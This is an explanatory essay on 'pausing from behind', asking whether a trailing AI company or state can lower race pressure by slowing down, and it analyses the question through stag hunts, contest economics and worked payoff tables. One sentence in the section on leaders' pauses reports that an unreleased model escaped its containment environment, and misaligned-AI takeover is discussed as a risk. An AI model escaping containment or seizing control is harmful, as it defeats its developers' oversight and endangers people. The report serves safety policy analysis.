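# Can a trailing AI developer credibly reduce race pressure by voluntarily falling behind?

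## Race pressure and the idea of falling behind on purpose

A handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and politicians in Washington speak of a race between the two countries. *Pause from behind losing heroically*, a post on an online forum, proposes making such a race less dangerous by "pausing from behind". A developer that is losing stops advancing so that the leader can slow down and take more care. The losing developer might also accept a handicap, such as a loss of chips or staff, that makes catching up harder.

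A developer can be a company or a state. The leader is the developer with the most advanced AI at a given time, and any developer behind it is a trailing developer (some writers say laggard, follower or underdog). The distance between them is the gap, or the leader's lead, and can be measured in capability or in months.

The proposal assumes that the leading developer hurries partly because it fears being overtaken. Race pressure is the part of a developer's haste that comes from this fear. Leaders also hurry for other reasons, such as satisfying customers and investors, and a rival cannot remove those reasons by falling behind.

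### Why developers trade safety for speed

Safety work takes time because a developer has to test a model, guard it against theft and correct faults that may show up only when it is nearly finished. Some precautions also make the product worse, because a closely supervised system may run more slowly or do less. A company without competitors could accept these drawbacks if it thought the danger serious, but one with a rival close behind must also consider that the rival might finish first, perhaps with a system built less carefully.

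Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, reduced this trade to a two-player game. In each round a player chooses Safe, which moves them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moves them one and a half steps and pays more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raises the player's own risk of a setback if they win or tie, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version. Participants often chose Unsafe even when the ceiling was 90 percent. The payoffs for a single round help explain why. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game to compare language models with people, reports that a safe player earns 1.0 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe player earns 2.4 and 2.0 respectively. Unsafe therefore pays more within the round whatever the rival does, and any setback comes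 only at the end. An important limitation of the game is that a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas the gravest worries about advanced AI concern harm to everyone.

People inside the companies describe the same bind. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues similarly in its safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Both groups have a stake in this argument, since it gives a company an excuse not to try slowing down alone.

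Some critics doubt that there is a race at all. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest between the United States and China has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too fast for anyone to stay far ahead. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model four months after OpenAI released o1, the first model of that type. They also argue that politicians who talk of a race help to create one, since each country sees the other's investment as a threat. They may well be right that coming first would not bring a decisive victory. But race pressure depends on what the leader believes, and a leader who wrongly expects such a victory will hurry just as much.

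### How a lead becomes time

Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B, meaning that B, working at full speed, would need six months to reach A's current level. A can then stop for at most six months before B catches up. Slowing to half speed would gain A no more time for safety work than stopping. B would need twelve months to catch up, but A would make six months' worth of progress in that time, so it would again have gained six months.

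How long A can stop before B catches up depends on what B does. If B drops to half speed, A can stop for twelve months. If B stops for three months and then resumes at full speed, A can stop for nine. If B stops for good, it no longer limits how long A can stop, although another company, C, may.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied this reasoning to countries in April 2025. He wrote that if the United States and other democracies had a clear lead, they might use part of it to learn what goes on inside AI models before building truly powerful ones. He thought a lead of even one or two years could be enough. If the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected any slowdown to be "essentially impossible".

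His company, Anthropic, has since written a version of this into its policy. If it has a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead, though it says it might also pause in other circumstances. The economic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a similar pattern for two firms, in which the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can support, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower always races in that pattern, so the pattern does not show what would happen if the follower paused.

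### Best responses, equilibria and promises

Whether A would use the extra time depends on what it expects B to do, and vice versa. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, has terms for this that a small example can introduce. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Each country puts the chance of human extinction at 50 percent if it wins and 60 percent if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 percent, and the resulting world is a compromise between what the two countries want.

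Carlsmith gives no values for the outcomes, so this example assumes that each country scores extinction at 0, a world on its rival's terms at 50, the compromise at 75 and a world on its own terms at 100. It also assumes that if both rush, each is equally likely to come first. The table gives the average score for each pair of choices, with country A's score first.

| | B goes slow | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
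| A goes slow | 67.5, 67.5 | 20, 50 |
| A rushes | 50, 20 | 35, 35 |

A's best response is the choice that gives it the higher score, given B's choice. A scores higher by rushing if B rushes (35 rather than 20) and by going slow if B goes slow (67.5 rather than 50). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other. This table has two, one in which both countries go slow and one in which both rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but must settle for a hare if they doubt one another.

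Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing is each side's best move whatever the other does, and both end up with a result that neither wanted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to both companies and countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same view and rejects it, partly by arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

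Small changes in the assumptions turn one game into the other. Suppose that going slow together cut the risk of extinction only to 40 percent. Mutual slowness would then be worth 45 to each country, less than the 50 it could get by rushing while its rival held back. The same thing happens if the risk does fall to 10 percent but each country regards its rival's victory as no better than extinction, because the compromise is then worth only 50 and a nine-in-ten chance of it is worth 45. So the dispute over which game the developers are playing is largely about how much going slow would reduce the risk and how bad it would be to lose. Each player also acts on its own estimates of these, and Carlsmith points out that an actor who does not believe in the danger may rush whatever anyone else does.

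A promise is credible if the party making it will still want to keep it when the time comes. Under the scores in the table, "we will go slow if you do" is credible, because a country whose rival has gone slow gets 67.5 by keeping its word and 50 by breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the same promise is not credible unless the country backs it with a commitment, a step that prevents or penalizes a later change of course. A trailing developer's promise to stay behind is tested once the leader slows down, because the developer might then be able to catch up.

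### Five steps that all have to work

In the table the two countries choose at the same time and from equal positions. Pausing from behind starts with one side moving first, from a losing position, and it lowers the danger only if a chain of events follows:

1. The trailing developer slows down.
2. The leader learns of it.
3. The leader expects it to last.
4. The leader slows down in turn.
5. The time gained lowers the risk.

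Each step can fail. Even if each had an 80 percent chance of succeeding after the earlier steps succeeded, they would all succeed only about one time in three.

The trailing developer may be unwilling to stop, since it may still hope to win or think a second-best AI well worth having. The case for stopping is strongest when it cannot win anyway and would rather lose safely than lose in a catastrophe. There is also some evidence that people who fall behind do the opposite of what the proposal asks. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants tended to choose Unsafe more when they were behind than when they were ahead. That finding is exploratory, because the researchers looked for it after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses.

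A pause can ease pressure on the leader only if the leader knows about it, and outsiders cannot easily see what a company is training. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post by StanislavKrym, asked how anyone could distinguish this from the usual break in pretraining, when a company has finished that stage for one set of models and moves on to later stages. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want stronger evidence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that outside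 evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, which would give rivals some verification.

Even a pause that everyone can see may be brief. If A expects B to resume after one month, A's six-month lead grows to seven months. If A suspects that B could find a better method during the pause and overtake it, A may decide not to slow down.

The leader may also keep its longer lead and continue without slowing down. In 2025 Amodei was "quite skeptical" that even companies within democratic countries could slow down to address risk, because AI is worth so much money. His own company's delay suggests that a leading developer will sometimes give up a few weeks, although Anthropic was not responding to a rival's pause. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one withdraws, another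 may still be just behind the leader.

Finally, the extra time has to do some good. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because studying the models of that time would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that an extra year or two, spent on making models reliably do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit of a delay also depends heavily on which work stops. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, Anthropic's six-week delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Still, a trailing developer could give up its whole position in the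 race and achieve little beyond postponing a training run.

### Other ways to slow a race

In a joint slowdown, several developers hold back on the understanding that the others will too, through an agreement or under a common regulator. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for governments to build the tools for this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants companies to slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He favours pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety work allows. A trailing developer can pause without anyone's agreement, so it can act immediately, but it has no assurance that the leader will respond.

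A leader can also pause by itself, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Anthropic's delay was a pause of this kind, and so was OpenAI's in August 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company halted its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. Such pauses use up the leader's margin over its rivals, whereas a trailing developer that stops adds to it. Carlsmith calls slowing down even if that means falling behind "dropping out of the race", and he lists several motives for it. A company might refuse to build something it thinks could destroy humanity even if others will build it anyway, or it might want to relieve the pressure on those still racing. Only the second is the motive for pausing from behind, though the leader gains the same room either way.

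Export controls slow a trailing developer without its consent. The size of the lead doesn't depend on why B is slow, and Amodei expected well-enforced controls on chip sales to China to produce the lead of one or two years that he hoped democracies could use. But a country's inability to buy chips is no evidence of its intentions, and it gives the country a strong incentive to smuggle chips or learn to make its own. One advantage for the leader is that it decides how long the controls last, so it doesn't have to rely on its rival's promises. A trailing developer that voluntarily gave up chips could offer some of the same assurance, provided that it couldn't quickly get them back.

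## The argument for pausing from behind

In November 2025, a forum post proposed pausing from behind, which its author also calls "Losing Heroically". The post starts from a simplified race between two developers. Whichever builds superintelligence first either gains complete control of the world or loses control of its AI, which then kills everyone. The longer the leader pauses before that point, the less likely its AI is to kill everyone. A trailing developer that cannot win will either live in a world the leader controls or be killed by the leader's AI. It can still influence which of these happens, and the author argues that it should.

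### What the argument requires

The author gives four conditions under which the trailing developer does best to stop and to convince the leader that it has stopped:

1. It has no chance of catching up while both developers keep to their current speeds.
2. The leader will not slow down out of caution for long enough to let it overtake.
3. It would rather lose and survive than see an AI take over.
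4. The first developer to cross some threshold of capability will control the world, so coming second brings no reward worth racing for.

If all four hold, the trailing developer gains nothing by racing. It has reason to pause even if the leader probably won't respond and catastrophe is unlikely, because even a small chance of slightly reducing the risk is better than none.

The plan is meant to slow the leader down, but its second condition excludes a leader that would slow down while its rival was still racing, because the rival might then overtake it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this situation "Subversion". In their model, two states each choose between racing and pausing. For some parameter values, the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the trailing state races because it sees a small chance of overtaking the leader.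 A leader's reputation for caution can therefore give its rival a reason to keep racing.

The leader can wait without endangering its victory if it can tell when its rival resumes, if the rival can't catch up as long as the leader resumes too, and if no new method that would change this appears during the pause. It doesn't have to trust its rival to stay paused, since it can restart when the rival does. Even a leader that thinks the danger is small has something to gain from waiting. How long it waits depends on how many months it would give up for a given reduction in risk. The author would accept a few months' delay to remove a risk of only 1 or 2 percent, but concedes that other people may feel differently.

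In May 2026 the author added a note to the post saying they mostly no longer agreed with it. They thought AI might improve too abruptly for the scenario to play out, and that a short pause would be nowhere near enough to make superintelligence safe. These doubts concern how often the conditions would hold and how much a pause would achieve, not the logic of the argument. The post had drawn little discussion. One reader welcomed it as an alternative to treating the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, but wanted a richer model in which the players lack information, move repeatedly and face the superintelligence as a new player with its own interests.

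### When conceding pays

Few developers are certain to lose, and the author accepts that the conditions may hold only with some probability. A short calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose the trailing developer values a safe victory at 1, a safe defeat at v and a catastrophe at 0. Let q be the developer's chance of winning if it races, and r the risk of catastrophe. If it concedes, the leader slows down with probability p, which reduces r by x.

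A developer that races avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − r. It then wins with probability q and otherwise loses, so racing is worth (1 − r)·[q + (1 − q)·v]. A developer that concedes has no chance of winning, but its chance of survival rises to 1 − r + p·x, so conceding is worth (1 − r + p·x)·v. Conceding is the better choice when

p·x·v > (1 − r)·q·(1 − v)

The left side is the extra chance of survival multiplied by v, the value of surviving as the loser. The right side is the chance of a safe victory multiplied by the winner's advantage, 1 − v, which is how much more a safe win is worth than a safe loss.

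The table shows the highest chance of winning at which conceding is still worthwhile, assuming a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and a 50 percent chance that the leader responds.

| Value of losing safely (v) | Leader's pause removes 10 points of risk | Leader's pause removes 1 point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 6% |

If q is zero, the right side of the inequality is also zero, and conceding is worthwhile for any positive p, x and v. The author therefore did not need beliefs about the leader or the danger. A developer with even a modest chance of winning does need them, and the author's later doubt about short pauses would move such a developer from the middle column to the last one.

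The decision depends most on how much the developer values losing. A developer that thinks defeat is nearly as good as victory should concede even with an even chance of winning, whereas one that thinks defeat is nearly as bad as catastrophe should race unless it has almost no chance. The severity of catastrophe also matters. Roussel and colleagues score a safe victory at 1 and a safe defeat at 1 minus the winner's advantage, but the loss from catastrophe, C, can be much larger than 1. On their scale, the left side of the inequality becomes p·x·(v + C). If C equals the value of victory, a state that places no value on defeat should concede only when its chance of winning is below about 6 percent. If C is ten times as large, the threshold rises to 62.5 percent. Two governments that dread defeat equally could therefore reach opposite decisions because one considers extinction worse.

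The assumed risk of 20 percent matters less. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk if states race, based on surveys of AI researchers, and none if they pause completely. With those figures, an even chance of a response, and v at 0.5, the threshold is about 9 percent. A much higher risk would favour conceding, because victory would be less likely to be worth having. If the risk were 90 percent and the leader's pause still removed only ten points of it, the threshold would be 50 percent.

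The inequality also assumes that the risk is the same whoever wins, which developers often dispute. Suppose v is 0.5 and the leader's victory carries a 20 percent risk. A trailing developer that puts the risk of its own victory at 10 percent should concede if its chance of winning is below 5 percent, slightly lower than the earlier threshold. If winning required cutting enough corners to raise its own risk to 40 percent, the threshold would be 12.5 percent. At 60 percent, it would value its own victory no more than the leader's and should concede whatever its chances. Developers tend to rate their own safety work highly, so assuming equal risk probably makes conceding look more attractive than it would to them.

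According to an older argument, giving up the race helps even if the leader never slows down. The author's note recommends Grace (2022), *Let's think about slowing down AI*, as a much better argument than the post's own. Grace describes two players who divide their effort between safety and speed, one of whom spends nothing on safety. If the other player put everything into safety, its chance of winning would fall from 50 percent to zero, but half of its safety work would carry over to the rival. In Grace's model, an AI built without safety work has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, plus a 7 percent chance of leaving the world stuck with something mediocre, and the rival would make slightly worse use of a safe victory. The player should still give up its chance of winning, because a safer victory by the rival is worth more than an even chance of winning carelessly itself.

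Grace's result roughly agrees with the inequality. If the shared work is certain to remove half of the 7 percent risk and the rival's safe victory is worth 0.95, conceding is the better choice when the developer's chance of winning is below about 70 percent. This calculation leaves out the mediocre outcome. Much depends on the assumption that the winner will use the loser's research. A plan summarised in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* considers a similar move by a responsible company that is in the lead. The company would stop advancing, let others overtake it, put all its resources into safety and share the results. According to the plan, competitors might well fail to apply the methods properly, though it warns that this would be a convenient belief for a company. It also predicts that chief executives will reject the idea because they will want to stay ahead.

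### Would only a harmless rival concede?

One objection is that the developers most willing to pause are the ones whose pause matters least. The better a rival's chance of winning, the more pressure it puts on the leader, but the more it loses by stopping. A rival that still hopes to win has a reason to hurry when it is behind. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives this some support. Winners had on average chosen Unsafe more often than losers, and they suggest that players who were behind chose it because it offered a chance to recover.

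The reply depends on what "no chance" means. In the post, it means that the trailing developer cannot catch up while both keep moving, though it may still be able to overtake a leader that stops. Suppose company A is four months ahead of company B and needs ten months to make its next system safe. B cannot win while A races, but if A stops to work on safety, B catches up after four months, so A loses the other six months of that work.

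Several writers on AI safety think leaders will be short of time in this way. Their plan for a responsible leading company assumes that a competitor would overtake the company within one to twelve months if it stopped. The company would spend most of that lead on a pause and keep a little for later. Even so, they think the most likely result is arguably a takeover by a misaligned AI, because the company would have too few resources to make its systems reliably safe. If they are right, a competitor that gave the company more time would help, though nobody knows how many months would be enough.

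Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, made a related point about states in May 2025, in the comments on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. He opposed a pause by the United States alone because it was leading, so pausing would narrow the gap and leave less slack for safety work. Larks, another commenter, replied that one country's pause might give the other a commanding lead or persuade it to pause too, and suggested imagining how good it would be if China credibly paused by itself. Shulman thought these outcomes possible but less likely. But his reasoning favours a pause by the trailing country, since that would widen the gap.

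The reply does not work for every gap. Suppose a leader could usefully spend twelve months on safety, with each month removing one percentage point of risk. A rival's concession makes ten more months available if the lead is two months, only one more if it is eleven, and none if it is twelve or longer. With the other values as in the middle row of the table, the rival should concede at a two-month gap if its chance of winning is below about 6 percent, at six months if it is below about 4 percent, and at eleven months if it is below 0.6 percent. Its chance of winning also falls as the gap grows, so there will be a range of gaps where it should concede only if that chance falls faster than the benefit does. A state cut off from the best chips might be in that range, but a company a few months behind probably isn't, because its next model could put it in front. The calculation also assumes the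 most favourable case, a single rival that stays stopped. Any others close behind would have to stop as well.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* offers some indirect support for this argument, though the follower in its model never concedes. One step in its proof is that a firm can pause by itself and still benefit from its rival's incentive to avoid disaster, so it doesn't need the rival's goodwill. The hope that a leader with room to slow down would do so rests on the same reasoning.

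### Prizes for second place

The fourth condition, that only the winner gains anything, is the hardest to accept. The post acknowledges that a second-rate superintelligence could be extremely valuable if AI improves gradually and defence is easier than attack. A trailing country could then use its own AI to protect itself, even from a country with a better one. If the race has no finish line, as Arbel and Tokson argue, a country may be able to stay comfortably in second place for years.

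A small benefit from having its own AI is enough to change a losing developer's decision. Suppose a developer has no chance of winning, a v of 0.5 and the same risks as in the middle column of the table. Racing is worth 0.40 to it and conceding is worth 0.425, so it should concede. If having its own AI raised the value of a safe defeat from 0.50 to 0.54, racing would be worth 0.432 and the developer should keep going. Many companies that never expect to lead can still earn money from their models, so this may be a more common reason for refusing to concede than hope of victory.

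Only the benefits a developer gets from having its own advanced AI count against stopping. Matthew Barnett, another commenter in the discussion with Shulman, argued that higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs would reach people well beyond the company that finished first. A developer that had stopped would share in those gains, so they raise the value of a safe defeat and make conceding more attractive.

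A pause might also leave some of that private benefit intact. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a March 2026 blog post written as a dialogue, distinguishes training new models from running existing ones, which could continue during a pause. A trailing company could therefore keep serving its customers for a while, but they would have less and less reason to stay if the leader kept improving its product.

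### Fear of the leader

Some developers may regard the leader's victory as worse than catastrophe. For them, v is below zero and making the leader's victory safer makes things worse, so they should race even with no chance of winning. The post notes that such a developer might race in order to raise the risk of an AI takeover, and doesn't dismiss the possibility that it would be right.

Few governments are likely to go that far, but many could put v close to zero. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' June 2026 article *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* attributes the race to states that fear dependency, militaries that fear surprise and governments that fear strategic inferiority. A government with these fears will not be reassured to hear that it would survive its defeat. Grace argued with friends about whether this is reasonable. She suggested that any humans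 with a vast intelligence to help them might have a similar chance of creating a good future. Her friends replied that the other side might be more foolish and permanently impose a poorly considered version of its values. Some of this disagreement is about the rival's character, which the rival could try to change. The post suggests that conceding would be easier if the leader intended to treat everyone kindly.

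Conceding also means accepting that one developer will hold enormous power. The author replies that when the conditions hold, power is already about as concentrated as it can be. This is fair with regard to who wins, since if the trailing developer has a 3 percent chance, its withdrawal raises the leader's chance only from 97 to 100 percent. But withdrawal may also change how the leader behaves, because a leader with no serious rival has less need to compromise. With v at 0.5 and the risks as before, a developer with a 3 percent chance values racing at 0.412 and conceding at 0.425. If its withdrawal made the leader's rule only slightly worse, so that v fell to 0.48, conceding would be worth 0.408 and racing would be better. The author doesn't consider this effect, which could easily outweigh the gain in safety.

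The people who would live under the winner have no say in the trailing developer's decision. Its executives might expect to do well under the leader and so concede more readily than is good for everyone else. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project lists the concentration of AI power in countries and companies among the problems that a slower timeline could reduce. A pause from behind might slow the timeline, but it does so by making the leader's position more secure.

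The project's own plan is instead a joint regime between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that China might agree because it is losing the race, so an "enforced tie" would be in its favour. The March dialogue also says that the side that is behind has the stronger incentive to pause. But that incentive is for a pause by both sides, and the dialogue adds that almost nobody wants one side to pause alone. Grace had earlier observed that if fear of China was all that kept the United States from slowing down, China was well placed to propose that they slow down together. A trailing state that thinks it can get a tie has good reason to keep racing until the leader agrees to one.

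## Why a weaker contestant can gain by committing to less effort

Economists who study contests have found that a weak competitor can benefit from holding back even when there is no risk of catastrophe and the worst outcome is losing. If it visibly commits to less effort, its stronger rival doesn't need to try as hard, and both can end up better off.

In a contest, each player spends something it cannot recover, such as money or staff time, for a chance at a prize. Whoever spends more is more likely to win, but not certain to. Economists have applied this model to lobbying, lawsuits, elections and patent races. If two players choose their efforts at the same time, the one with a better than even chance of winning is the favourite and the other is the underdog.

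Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, asked how much effort each contestant would choose if it could commit before its rival chose. He found that the favourite would commit to more effort than when both choose at once, and the underdog to less. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, explain that the favourite's optimal effort rises with the underdog's effort, while the underdog's optimal effort falls as the favourite's effort rises.

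Extra effort matters most in a close contest. If the underdog tries harder, the contest becomes closer and the favourite gains more from trying harder too. An underdog that chooses first therefore commits to less effort so that the favourite will also try less. A favourite that chooses first commits to more effort, because this makes the contest more lopsided and discourages the underdog.

### A worked example

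Suppose each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and the prize is worth 2 to the favourite and 1 to the underdog. The favourite's advantage could instead be that it is twice as good at turning effort into progress, which may be closer to a leading AI company's position. Baik and Lee (2024), in *Three-player contests with a potential inactive player*, multiply a player's ability by the value it puts on the prize to get its "composite strength".

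If the favourite spends f and the underdog spends u, the favourite's payoff is 2f/(f + u) − f. It should keep spending until one more unit of effort adds only one unit of expected prize. That happens when 2u/(f + u)² = 1, so its best effort is

f = √(2u) − u

The same steps give the underdog's best effort:

u = √f − f

When both contestants choose at the same time, each effort must be the best response to the other. The only positive efforts that satisfy both equations are f = 0.444 and u = 0.222.

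If the underdog commits first, it knows the favourite will follow the first equation, so total effort will be √(2u) and the underdog's chance of winning will be u/√(2u), or √(u/2). Its payoff is therefore √(u/2) − u, which is highest when u is 0.125. The favourite's effort is then 0.375. If the favourite goes first, it chooses an effort of 1, which is just enough to make the underdog give up. *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, by Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista, gives general formulas for either order.

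| Who chooses first | Underdog's effort | Favourite's effort | Underdog's chance of winning | Underdog's payoff | Favourite's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.222 | 0.444 | 33% | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| Underdog | 0.125 | 0.375 | 25% | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Favourite | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 1 |

By going first, the underdog loses 0.083 in expected winnings, a twelfth of a prize it values at 1, but saves 0.097 in effort, for a small net gain of about 0.014. The favourite gains 17 times as much, because it exerts less effort and also wins more often.

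The underdog cuts its effort by 44 percent but still competes. If it cut by more than three-quarters, it would do worse than if both contestants had chosen their effort at the same time, and if it stopped altogether, it would get nothing. The example therefore supports a trailing developer slowing down somewhat or giving up some of its chips, but not pausing completely. A complete pause would still need the fear of catastrophe to justify it.

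The underdog must also be unable to change its mind. Once the favourite has settled on an effort of 0.375, the underdog would gain by raising its own effort to 0.237. The underdog's payoff would rise to 0.150 and the favourite would get 0.850, less than if it had never reduced its effort. A favourite that expects this will not reduce its effort, and an underdog that exerts an effort of 0.125 against it gets only 0.095.

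A weaker underdog should hold back more. If the prize is worth 5 to the favourite and 1 to the underdog, the underdog's best effort is 0.05 when it commits first, down from 0.139 when both choose at once, and the favourite cuts its effort from 0.694 to 0.45. The underdog's payoff rises by 80 percent, though only from 0.028 to 0.05. *Commitment in Symmetric Contests* (Possajennikov, 2008) proves for a broad class of contests that neither of two equal players can gain by committing first. In the safety argument, by contrast, holding back achieved less when the rival was far behind, because it had little extra time to offer the leader. The results differ because the favourite in a contest exerts a lot of effort even against a weak opponent, and so has a lot it can cut.

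### Who would choose to go first

Dixit took the order of moves as given. Baik and Shogren in 1992 and Leininger in 1993 independently added a first stage in which the two players decide whether to choose their efforts early or late. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi report that the underdog always goes first and the favourite always waits.

The table shows why the two contestants agree on who moves first. The underdog does best by going first. The favourite does best by going second, after seeing the underdog's choice, though it would still rather go first than choose at the same time. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994), a comment on Leininger's work, notes that total spending is also lower than under simultaneous choice. In the example, it falls from 0.667 to 0.5. This result is encouraging for pausing from behind, because nobody has to force the weaker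 side to move first or persuade the stronger side to wait.

The gain from committing to less effort depends on the two sides knowing each other's strength. Brookins and colleagues work out what happens when each player knows only its own value for the prize. A player that values the prize at 300, and knows that its rival values it at 600, should commit to an effort of 37.5, compared with the 67 it would choose if both players moved at once. If the rival's value is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 900, the player should commit to about 56, partly because it may turn out to be the stronger one. On this reasoning, a trailing company or state that is unsure how determined the leader is would hold back less.

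### Judo economics and the puppy dog ploy

Economists Gelman and Salop had already described a similar tactic in business in 1983. In what they called "judo economics", a small company enters a large company's market and deliberately limits how many customers it can serve. Suppose the large company sells to 100 customers at $10 each and has no production costs. The newcomer charges $8 but can serve only 10 people. If the large company matches that price, it has to do so for everyone, and takes in $800. If it lets the 10 customers go, it takes in $900. Matching the price becomes the better choice once the newcomer can serve more than 20 people, so the newcomer is safe only while its limit is believable. The limit would be less believable if the newcomer could quickly open a second factory.

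In the "puppy dog ploy", which Fudenberg and Tirole described in 1984, a company stays small or weak to avoid provoking its rivals. For example, it might pass up an investment that would lower its costs, because lower costs would lead it to cut prices and its rivals would then cut theirs. The ploy depends on rivals responding in kind. If they would instead retreat from a stronger competitor, Fudenberg and Tirole recommend investing heavily and looking tough, which they call being a "top dog". Both strategies can work in Dixit's contest, because the favourite responds in kind to the underdog while the underdog retreats from the favourite.

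The small companies in these examples keep something by staying small. The judo newcomer keeps its 10 customers. A paused AI company would likewise keep selling its existing models, but a state that wanted AI only for military supremacy would have much less to keep.

### When looking costs something

All these results assume the second player can see the first player's move for free. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, suppose instead that the second player must pay to see that move. However small the price, commitment loses all its value, and both players spend as much as they would if they chose at the same time.

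Suppose the favourite in the worked example expects the underdog to spend 0.125. It has no reason to pay to check, so it simply spends 0.375. But an underdog that knows the favourite won't check would rather spend 0.237. The favourite can work this out too, and the only efforts that neither player wants to change are the original 0.444 and 0.222.

This result is surprisingly harsh, and it depends on what the second contestant can observe. Morgan and Várdy contrast effort with its outcome. A long jumper sees how far a rival has jumped, but not how hard the rival tried. Luck affects the distance, so nobody can predict it exactly, and the second jumper will pay to learn it if the price is low enough. Commitment then keeps its full value. A leading AI company may therefore have more reason to test a rival's best model than to check a budget it thinks it can predict, although the rival might have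 a better model it hasn't shown.

In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse lets the second player pay for a more or less accurate signal of the first player's effort, instead of choosing between a perfect view and none. Commitment can keep its value in this model if the first player chooses its effort partly at random, because the second player then has something to learn from the signal. But Pelosse states the result for a favourite that moves first, so it is only indirect evidence that an underdog's commitment would keep its value.

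An underdog can also save its rival the effort of observing it by disclosing information voluntarily. Baik and Lee (2012) studied contests between two groups, each of which may reveal how it would share the prize among its members. The sharing rule matters to the other group because it affects how hard its rival's members will work. When the groups are unequal, both do better if the underdog reveals its rule and the favourite keeps its own secret. A trailing AI company that opened its computing records to the leader would be making a similar choice.

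### A third contestant

Holding back can backfire when there is another underdog. Suppose B is the underdog from the worked example and C is a second one that also values the prize at 1. If all three players choose at once, the favourite's effort is 0.48 and each underdog's is 0.16. If B instead commits to half as much, 0.08, before the others choose, C raises its effort to 0.193 and B's payoff falls from 0.040 to 0.028. The favourite cuts its effort by only 3 percent, to 0.466, whereas without C it would have responded to the halving of B's effort with a 19 percent cut. B would do best to commit to 0.208, more than its original 0.16.

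Adding a third player also changes the order of moves. In their 2024 article, Baik and Lee cite an earlier finding that three moderately unequal players all choose to act early. A player who waited would face two rivals who would not hold back, because they are also competing with each other. Baik and Lee then find that when the players are very unequal, a pattern similar to the two-player one can return. In that pattern, the strongest player waits, at least one of the others goes first, and total effort is lower than if all three had chosen at once. The weakest player may make no effort. A company far behind two close leaders might therefore already be putting no pressure on them, so it could not reduce the pressure by holding back.

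### What people do in the laboratory

The theory requires players to work backwards from the other side's likely response, but people in experiments often do something simpler. In *Favorites and Underdogs*, Shogren and Baik (1992) gave favourites the first move, and the results partly matched the theory. Favourites spent more than they would in equilibrium if both sides moved at once, as Dixit had predicted, and underdogs often chose their best response. This supports the half of Dixit's result that concerns favourites, in which moving first makes the race more intense.

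Brookins and colleagues ran two-player contests in which the players valued the prize equally or unequally. In one version, the players did not know each other's values. Two players who value the prize equally should each spend a quarter of its value. First movers spent, on average, half of what the prize was worth to them. Second movers often either spent so little that they had less than a 10 percent chance of winning, or matched or slightly exceeded the first mover's spending.

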